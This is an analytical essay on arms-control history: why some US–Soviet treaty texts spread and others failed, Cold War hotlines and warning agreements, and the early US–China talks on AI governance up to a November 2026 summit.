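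On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They set no timetable and did not mention a treaty on reducing their arsenals. China has consistently refused three-way reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

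The full text of the Shenzhen leaders' statement, which Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) prints in Greek, has four points and does not mention the NPT. The five recognised nuclear powers had gone further in January 2022, when they said they remained committed to the treaty, including Article VI, in a statement reproduced in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so even this stronger wording was a poor predictor of relations among the powers. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says the Shenzhen leaders also pledged cooperation on AI, but the printed text contains no such pledge.

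In the Shenzhen declaration, the three powers only promised to talk, without setting a date for the first meeting, so they have not settled the core of any new rule. By August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union had a draft treaty to show other governments, with only the article on safeguards left blank.

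## Other treaties that began with a US–Soviet text

The United States and the Soviet Union privately agreed on the text of several other treaties before presenting it to other governments, as they did with the NPT. The table compares six arms control treaties that attracted many members, three US–Soviet rules that did not spread, and the 1997 landmine ban, which neither power led. Membership figures are rounded.

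| Rule | Who proposed it first | Common US–Soviet text? | Members | Verification | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | India, 1954 | Yes, with Britain | 125 | Each state's own sensors | Yes, among members |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States, 1960 | No, rival drafts merged at the UN | Nearly 120 | Own satellites, visits to Moon bases | No known breach |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Malta, 1967 | Yes, 1969 | 95 | Observation at sea | No known breach |
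| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Britain, 1968 | Yes, 1971 | Nearly 190 | None, only complaints | Soviet Union broke it for nearly two decades |
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Soviet Union, 1974 | Yes, 1975 | Nearly 80 | None, only complaints | No known breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Many states, over decades | No, but a bilateral accord in 1990 | 193 | International inspectors | Mostly, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
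| Radiological weapons ban | Both powers, mid-1970s | Yes, 1979 | None | Never settled | Never became a treaty |
| Strategic arms limits, 1972–2010 | United States, 1964 | Bilateral treaties | 2 | Satellites, later inspections | Mostly, until the last expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, 1981 | Bilateral treaty, opened to others in 2007 | 2, plus some Soviet successors | Inspections until 2001 | Collapsed in 2019 |
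| Landmine ban, 1997 | Campaigners, then Canada | No | 160 | Members' own reports | Mostly, but five members have left |

The partial test ban outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China did not join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, the Seabed Treaty bans them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal strip, and the environmental modification convention bans methods of warfare such as manipulating the weather.

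Ireland had the idea for the NPT, and the United States and the Soviet Union settled the text. Much the same happened with India's idea for a test ban, Malta's for a treaty on the seabed, and Britain's for a ban on biological weapons.

Two of the six treaties that spread were only partly bilateral-first. In 1963, three years before the superpowers submitted rival drafts of the Outer Space Treaty, the UN General Assembly had asked every state to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Chemical Weapons Convention was drafted by a conference of about forty states over more than a decade. The two powers helped in June 1990 by agreeing to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. But the United States wanted to keep 2% of its original stock until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. Other governments objected to another treaty with two classes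 of members, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. The conference finished the text the following year.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

For decades negotiators had treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject. Britain proposed separating them in 1968, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft convention on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union replied in September with a draft that covered both, warning that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain because it saw biological weapons as the easier problem. According to the State Department's history of the convention, the U.S. government reasoned that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and many states kept them as a deterrent, so those states would want reliable proof that others were giving them up too.

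Nixon renounced all biological warfare on 25 November 1969 and added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. Nixon's example did not persuade the Soviet Union, which insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971. The two powers then took only four months to produce identical drafts, which copied some of the NPT's language, including its ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

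The General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the convention a "sham". Both countries joined in 1984.

France was right about the controls. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* notes that the two powers had removed two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site verification. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto an investigation of itself. The two governments had left out the provisions most likely to expose any violations of their own, but the realistic alternative was probably no treaty, because Moscow was not accepting inspectors on its territory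 in 1971.

The Soviet Union went on to violate the ban on biological weapons on a large scale. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a new generation of these weapons to some time between 1969 and 1971, and the start of the programme to about 1972. If that is right, Soviet leaders chose to expand their programme while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. The programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the programme.

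Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme closed. Officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to saying it was purely defensive. Zilinskas warns that parts of it may survive, but outsiders cannot check because the military institutes are closed to them.

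The Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a US deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied a secret American programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but the campaign had given Moscow a reason to doubt it, and the treaty provided no inspections with which to check.

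Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in the 1990s to add the verification provisions it lacks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has sections on Chinese, North Korean, Iranian and Russian compliance with the convention.

The number of members is therefore a poor measure of whether the rule worked. Dozens of states had joined by the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. But most members have never built such weapons, and the Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of excuses, the norm existed even in Moscow, though it didn't stop the programme.

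### The INF invitation

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all of them under inspection. *Globalising the INF Treaty* (Huisken, 2008) gives totals of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. When the two countries later asked others to give up such missiles, they had already given up their own, whereas they kept their nuclear weapons while asking others to forgo them under the NPT.

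Russia came to dislike this arrangement because China, India, Pakistan and Iran, all much closer to Russia than to the United States, were free to build missiles that Russia could not. By 2005 Russian officials were talking about leaving. On 25 October 2007 the two governments instead presented a joint statement at the UN, inviting "all interested countries" to discuss making the ban global and destroying their missiles (U.S. State Department, 2007). The American delegate, Christina Rocca, said that in 1987 the world had paid little attention to other countries' missiles, but that their number was now growing every day, according to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows 'Quantitatively and Qualitatively' Each Day* (2007).

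The statement offered nothing in return to the countries it addressed: no technology, no security guarantee, and no promise from the United States and Russia about their own longer-range missiles.

Russia followed with a draft in February 2008, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on eliminating intermediate and shorter range missiles, proposed by Russia* (2008). It would ban members from producing or flight-testing these missiles and require them to eliminate any they have. It leaves definitions, counting rules, data exchange and verification "subject to an agreement". These gaps probably don't explain why the proposal failed, since the first joint draft of the NPT had gaps too.

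Russia claimed that the United States and an "overwhelming majority of states" had backed the idea of making the INF Treaty multilateral at the UN, according to the Acronym Institute. Backing the idea did not commit states to anything at that stage. A year later, Russia was still asking the Conference on Disarmament to discuss it in detail, according to UN Geneva (2009). Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, later recalled that Russia had also approached NATO governments, above all Britain and France, without success (Proto Thema's *Russia backs making INF Treaty multilateral to include NATO, China* (2018)).

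Huisken had predicted much of this in May 2008, when he listed what each country would have to scrap. Israel would lose its Jericho missiles, Saudi Arabia the missiles it had bought from China, and China several types of its own. Iran, Pakistan, India and North Korea would have to abandon their main missile programmes, and Japan would give up the option of matching its neighbours. (He also listed India's BrahMos cruise missile, apparently by mistake, since its advertised range was then about 290 kilometres.) But the United States and Russia would keep their intercontinental missiles, which most of these countries could not build. Huisken expected critics to call this another regime of haves and have-nots.

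He was less persuasive about why countries wanted the missiles. He thought they made little sense without nuclear warheads, so diplomats should concentrate on nuclear weapons. Iran has since fired hundreds of conventionally armed ballistic missiles at Israel. If governments also want such missiles for conventional warfare, persuading them to accept a global ban would be even harder than he thought.

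China had the least reason to accept the invitation. Baklitskiy (2019) says the treaty worked like a security guarantee for Beijing, because it limited the missiles that the United States and Russia could aim at China but not China's own. Joining would have meant limiting its own missiles in return for a benefit it already had. When Angela Merkel suggested in February 2019 that China join a new agreement, its senior diplomat, Yang Jiechi, refused outright. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, said that talks would have to include sea- and air-launched missiles, because China relies on land-based ones (VOA's *China Rebuffs Germany's Call for US Missile Deal With Russia*, 2019). The objection was convenient for China, but it was also fair, because the Americans had a large advantage at sea and in the air.

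By then the original treaty was ending. Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Moscow denied, and withdrew in August 2019. The alleged violation was the immediate cause, but *The INF Treaty*, an article from the US National Defense University, lists the growth of other countries' arsenals among the changes that led first Moscow and then Washington to reconsider the treaty. Its failure to spread beyond the original two powers therefore helped to end it. The partial test ban avoided this problem because neither superpower felt that French or Chinese atmospheric tests required it to resume its own.

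### A cheap ban that failed, and limits for two

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. No country had one in service, so a ban should have been easy to agree on. The Soviet Union proposed a general ban on new weapons of mass destruction in 1975, and its revised draft of 1977 listed radiological weapons as the first example, according to UNIDIR's *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2023). On 10 July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted an agreed proposal on radiological weapons to the Committee on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva body that had negotiated the NPT.

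The US–Soviet text on radiological weapons never became a treaty. The European Leadership Network blames several circumstances, including disputes about scope and definitions. The definition had to exclude nuclear weapons, and some governments disliked a text that seemed to treat those as acceptable. Sweden wanted to forbid attacks on nuclear power stations, which could release far more radiation than a purpose-built weapon. The Committee on Disarmament record *Ad Hoc Working Group on Radiological Weapons* (1983) indicates that the group had split in two by 1983, with an American coordinating one part and a Soviet official the other. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 probably made agreement harder. Other governments also had little reason to compromise, since delay put them in no new danger and the superpowers' interest let them ask for something they wanted more.

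The strategic arms limits differ because Washington and Moscow designed them for themselves and did not ask other countries to sign. They are therefore poor evidence about whether a bilateral text can spread. When the Trump administration tried to bring China into talks in 2020, Beijing called the invitation "surreal", according to DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020). Numerical limits written for two large and roughly equal arsenals do not extend easily to a third country. An equal ceiling would let China build up to the US and Russian level, and a freeze would keep its arsenal permanently smaller.

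### Landmines without the great powers

In the early 1990s, campaign groups began pressing for a ban on antipersonnel landmines. The UN talks worked by consensus and produced only restrictions. So in October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. More than 120 governments did. The United States took part in the final negotiations but left after failing to get exceptions, including one for Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also did not join.

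The Mine Ban Treaty came closest to a club-first sequence, though the club was unusually large. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the United States followed parts of the treaty for years without joining it. A norm can evidently spread widely even if neither of the leading powers joins.

The convention is weaker where the main threat is a great power that has not joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia, a non-member that had used mines heavily in Ukraine. The five had been willing to give up mines until they expected to need them against Russia. Ukraine, a member, had accepted American mines in 2024.

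### What separates the rules that spread

The next table compares the rules on three conditions. It leaves out the strategic limits, which the founders did not try to spread, and the landmine treaty, which they did not start. The entries are judgements, and a few are open to reasonable disagreement.

| Rule | Cost to the two powers | Did others want the weapon or activity? | Did the two powers accept the same rule? | Spread? |
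|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | Moderate | France and China did | Yes | Yes, without those two |
| Outer space, seabed, environmental modification | Low | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Low, since one had already stopped and the other cheated | A few | On paper | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | High | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | Low | Hardly anyone | Yes | No |
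| INF missiles | Already paid | Many | Yes, but they kept longer-range missiles | No |
| NPT | Low | Some, including important allies | No | Yes |

Other countries' demand for what a treaty banned fits the results best. Most of the treaties that spread banned things few governments were planning to do. France and China, the important holdouts from the test ban, wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The INF proposal would have required several governments to scrap missiles they considered essential, and none agreed. Radiological weapons are the exception, because low demand made a ban easy to accept but also gave governments little reason to finish negotiating it.

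The two powers proposed so many of these rules because they had little to give up, but that explains less about which countries followed. They did give up a great deal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required them to destroy combined stockpiles of roughly 70,000 tonnes. But their armies had come to see the weapons as a burden and the Cold War was over, so the cost was mostly financial. The convention also had a strong inspection system and restricted trade with non-members, which gave countries with chemical industries a reason to join.

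Binding the founders seems to help a rule spread, but INF shows that it is not enough. It does not seem necessary either, because the NPT spread without it. But the NPT is the only rule in the table that let the founders keep the weapon it forbade to others, and it also needed the most bargaining and pressure afterwards. That pressure included a threat to South Korea's reactor loans, which was not needed to get South Korea to accept the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed.

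So the superpowers drafted the NPT as they typically drafted such treaties, but its requirements for other countries were unusual. Including the NPT and the rules in the first table, Washington and Moscow agreed on a common text for six treaties meant for general membership, and five came into force. Three of those five (on the seabed, the environment and biological weapons) required little of most members, so it would be risky to infer from them that a joint text can persuade countries to give up something they badly want.

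The sample is also so small that reclassifying one treaty can matter. If the Chemical Weapons Convention counts as broad-first, which is how most of its text came about, the table no longer has a US–Soviet text that required both powers to destroy large arsenals and then spread. Nor is the sample random. The superpowers usually produced a joint text only when they expected enough support to make it worthwhile, so ideas they dropped earlier are missing. The cases are not independent, because many of the same diplomats worked on them in the same committee. The three conditions come from the cases they are supposed to explain, so they would need testing on other treaties.

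## Hotlines and warning agreements

War on the Rocks (2026) classes the US–China channel for AI incidents as a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither country and has no means of verification or enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union made five such agreements between 1963 and 1988. The two countries promised little more than to talk to each other or give warning, and other states copied most of the agreements.

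### Who has to warn whom

The first five rows of the table are US–Soviet agreements. The last two are open to all states.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who sends it | How soon | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Any emergency a leader thinks serious enough | Head of government | At once | Nothing |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained nuclear incident, a suspicious signal on warning systems, or a missile launch towards the other country | Government, by hotline if urgent | Immediately, or in advance for planned launches | Either side may ask for consultations |
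| Incidents at sea, 1972 | A dangerous exercise, or a collision or near miss | Navies and their attachés | Three to five days before an exercise | A complaint, then a yearly review |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Whatever other agreements require | Duty staff | Day or night | Regular line tests show a fault within hours |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range missile from land or submarine | The centres | At least 24 hours ahead | Consultations |
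| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and harm another state | The state where it happened | "Forthwith" | Consultations, sometimes arbitration |
| Hague Code, 2002 | A ballistic missile or space rocket launch | Subscribing government | Before launch, with no fixed minimum | Nothing |

The hotline leaves the most to a leader's judgement. In the 1963 *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but neither promised to send any. According to FAS, Washington wanted to keep the line mainly for military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

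The United States and the Soviet Union had both included a direct communications link in their rival disarmament plans at the UN. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of warning agreements by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), they made progress only after the Cuban missile crisis, when they moved the subject into bilateral talks.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came out of the talks on limiting strategic weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action against attacks by third countries. The Americans proposed warnings instead, and the two sides could agree on those. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about signs of interference with its early warning systems (the radars and satellites that detect incoming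 missiles).

The naval agreement goes slightly beyond warnings by forbidding certain manoeuvres, such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships, but it doesn't limit how many ships either side may have. In the 1960s Soviet ships had begun to push alongside American ones and shine lights at their bridges, and the US Navy did similar things. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to FAS. The crash of a Soviet bomber flying low over the carrier USS *Essex* that May therefore can't have been the original reason for the talks, although Alberque and colleagues trace them to it.

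Moscow agreed to talks in November 1970, and the negotiators then needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussions between naval staffs who worked away from political attention.

In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where Americans and Soviets would discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents such as nuclear terrorism. In 1987 the two governments agreed to a much narrower version, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These were offices for exchanging messages, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that critics blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the plan, but that CIA reports from the talks show the Soviet delegation insisted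 on the change.

In practice the centres' staff can do their work without involving a president. They translate and pass on notices that other agreements require, and they test the line with a human operator every two hours.

Under the 1988 launch agreement, each side tells the other the planned date, launch area and area of impact before launching a long-range missile. Passing on these notices was one of the centres' first jobs. The agreement extended to all long-range launches a requirement that the 1971 agreement had applied only to launches that left national territory in the other side's direction.

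### Copies of the hotline and the naval agreement

Alberque and colleagues list sixteen later hotlines, starting with France and the Soviet Union in 1966 and ending with China and the Philippines in 2024. The list makes hotlines look somewhat more successful than they are, because it includes a line between the leaders of China and India that the two countries agreed on in 2006 and announced in 2010 but that still doesn't work.

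The American and Soviet leaders showed that enemies could have a hotline without looking weak, which may have made later hotlines easier to propose. But most of the countries that set up later hotlines had obvious reasons of their own to want one. India and Pakistan connected their military operations chiefs after their 1971 war, and they would probably have wanted a line even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had never had one.

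The naval agreement is a better example of one agreement causing others. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen later versions, and the US Navy publishes its instructions for carrying out the original agreement so that other navies can use the same rules without negotiating a treaty. In 2014, navies around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which reuses many of the American and Soviet signals.

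Thirteen of the seventeen later agreements were with Moscow, however, and the first dates from 1984, twelve years after the original. Britain, Norway and Japan were meeting the same Soviet ships and aircraft that had worried the Americans, so they had their own reason to negotiate. The original agreement gave them a tested text, and it probably influenced the wording of their agreements more than their decision to negotiate.

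France and Britain also changed what they copied. Their accident agreements with the Soviet Union, signed in 1976 and 1977, left out the duty to give notice of missile launches. The risk reduction centres spread less. The United States set up separate links with Ukraine and Kazakhstan after the Soviet Union broke up, and its centre now handles messages with more than 50 countries and organisations, but similar centres proposed for India, Pakistan and China have not been set up. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 8 March 1988* (1988) records that the Soviet Union sent the agreement on the centres to the Geneva disarmament negotiators that month, though no other country could have joined it because it provided for one centre in Washington and one in Moscow.

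### From launch notices to the Hague Code

Two other pairs of states have agreed to notify each other of missile launches. India and Pakistan signed their agreement in 2005, after years of crises, including nuclear tests by both in 1998. Each gives at least 72 hours' notice before testing a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Russia and China signed theirs in 2009, because most Chinese long-range tests flew towards Russia. It covers missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres fired in particular directions, and now lets each side skip two notices a year. The two countries copied its rule for launches at sea from the US–Soviet agreement.

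The Hague Code of Conduct was an attempt to make launch notices a general practice. Subscribing states promise to announce ballistic missile and space rocket launches and to exchange information about their programmes every year. The promise is political and not legally binding. Around 150 states have subscribed, but China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not.

The US–Soviet agreement came first and influenced the Code's content, because the United States wanted to build on existing measures of that kind. But a club of states, the Missile Technology Control Regime, drafted the Code and then opened it to every UN member. North Korea's launch of a Taepodong missile in 1998 had convinced the regime's members that export limits were not enough. Russia proposed a more ambitious alternative with security guarantees and an international monitoring centre, but it failed.

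The two original powers then held the Code back. The United States delayed its launch notices while it waited for a new bilateral system with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. US notices began in June 2010. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the US centre sent 46 notices under the Code in 2017 and received none, and in 2022 it sent 114 and received 66. Some notices may have reached the United States by other routes, but exchange was clearly poor for years after the supposedly general rule took effect.

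China says that established missile powers wrote the Code for their own purposes and that the subject belongs at the UN. The complaint resembles China's early attack on the NPT. China does warn aircraft and ships before many tests, because international safety rules call for it, but these warnings describe a dangerous area without necessarily mentioning a missile.

In September 2024, China notified the United States and several other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, though no agreement with Washington required it to. Alberque and colleagues reasonably see the notification as a possible basis for one, but China may only have wanted to avoid alarm over its first such test since 1980.

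### Chernobyl and the duty to report accidents

A general duty to report nuclear accidents came about differently. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms and Sweden had asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to warn the United States of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but not of reactor accidents.

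The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, experts from about sixty countries met in Vienna and turned them into a convention in roughly four weeks. The convention opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and took effect a month later. More than 130 states now belong, making it the most widely accepted legal duty of this kind.

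Many countries negotiated the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident together from the start, after the Chernobyl disaster, and there is little sign that the 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement led to it. The Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation, its neighbours had just measured radioactive rain, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the right members and a draft. Neither superpower had to give up anything. The convention left reporting of nuclear weapons accidents optional, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

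The convention still depends on the government concerned admitting that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, and researchers traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had occurred. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia could also argue that it had no duty to report. A reporting rule needs a threshold, and the first state to judge whether an event has crossed it is usually the one with the most to hide.

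### What the lines have done

Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first crisis message over the hotline in 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to explain that the US aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it, not to join the war. The two powers used the hotline again during the 1973 war. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* and War on the Rocks both say that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election. But American officials said at the time that the message went through the risk reduction centres, which had begun handling cyber incidents in 2013.

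On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert while a military link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centres to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket and President Boris Yeltsin briefly considered whether his country was under attack. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

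Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Russia's centre would have passed the warning on, which is plausible because the centre belongs to the defence ministry. But they acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a misunderstanding that never happens leaves no record.

Routine contacts can survive bad relations. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual INCSEA review. Alberque and colleagues report that the review has taken place every year except 1994, 2004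 and 2014. The US and Russian navies held it in Moscow in May 2021.

Launch notices have held up even better. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but kept notifying the United States of missile launches, including that of the new Oreshnik missile it fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. That notice may have reassured Washington that the missile wasn't aimed at the United States, but it didn't protect Dnipro.

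### The calls China didn't take

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the US ambassador could not reach anyone senior in Beijing for hours. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China did not answer calls from American defence leaders and cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

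In most of these cases China broke no agreement by keeping silent. The 1998 maritime agreement obliges the two militaries to hold an annual meeting. The 2008 agreement on a telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice of a call, except in an emergency. The 2014 arrangement for the two governments to notify each other of major military activities is voluntary. In waters it claims, where many of the incidents happen, China will not apply the rules for encounters at sea. It also exempts its coast guard from the Pacific naval code.

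In its 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon concluded that Beijing treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward" the United States. The cancelled meetings, especially those after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, support this. A government can also use talks about communication to put off talks about its behaviour, and War on the Rocks warns that negotiating communication measures can become an end in itself.

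Chinese officials say that a power that creates crises near China's coast should stop doing so before asking for ways to manage them, and they worry that safety rules would encourage American ships to take more risks. They also refused to copy the 1972 naval agreement because, they said, it implied a hostile relationship like that of the Cold War. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an American critique of the idea, agrees that Cold War terms would be counterproductive and adds that a copy would not cover the coast guard vessels and fishing boats that do much of the harassing.

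China's silences sometimes have causes other than displeasure. Chinese officers need the Communist Party's approval before they talk to Americans in a crisis, and officials who are still trying to find out what happened may not want to speak for their leaders. These reasons seem to explain the silence in 2001 better than the one in 2023. Russia has also cut off contact in anger. In June 2017 it suspended a line for avoiding air accidents over Syria, then went back to using it.

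Defenders of these agreements can argue that launch notices are harder to withhold than calls between ministers. Each call is a political decision, while duty staff complete launch notices because an agreement requires it, and stopping them would itself alert the other side. China has accepted duties of this kind under its launch notification agreement with Russia, which it extended in 2020 for another ten years. This argument is good for accidents, where both governments want to be understood, but weaker for a crisis in which one of them wants the other to be nervous.

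### What can follow a warning agreement

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for wider measures. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban less than seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis gave them a reason to finish both agreements. The NPT took another five years because of a disagreement over a NATO nuclear fleet, which a hotline could not resolve.

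Warning agreements have reliably led to more warning agreements. They have also made arms limits easier to implement once governments wanted them. The risk reduction centres carried more than 25,000 notices under New START, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the negotiation of the centres as a complement to the missile talks of the 1980s. The centres provided the message service necessary for the missile treaties but didn't create the political will for them.

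Even with that political will, the two countries struggled to go further. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians were to share data on missile launches around the clock. Disputes over missile defence, liability and taxes delayed the centre for years, and it never opened, while the more modest 1988 agreement remained in effect.

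No warning agreement appears, by itself, to have led to a limit on what its two parties may build, or to a third country giving up something it wanted. India and Pakistan are probably the best test because they have tried so many of these measures without a treaty limiting their weapons. They have had a military hotline since 1971, have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, and have warned each other of missile tests since 2005. Both have kept enlarging their nuclear arsenals. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it didn't use the hotline and took two days to admit what had happened.

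## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have made two commitments about AI that both governments put in writing. In November 2024, each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Officials, mostly American, have described wider understandings that appear in neither government's list of outcomes.

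| Meeting | In published official accounts | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Separate descriptions of a discussion | None |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Both: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | China: the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | US: it will try to keep AI models from non-state actors |
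| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Both: a dialogue, another exchange by or in November, and an incident channel | China: the two will jointly prevent misuse of AI |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | China: Xi called for AI to stay under human control | US: humans must be involved in military decisions, and there will be "joint guardrails" |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva the following May. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation included officials from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Americans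 called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules.

Four participants in the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. They had some reason for suspicion, since Washington was already limiting China's access to the chips needed for advanced AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw the lesson from Geneva that each delegation should combine senior officials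 with real technical experts.

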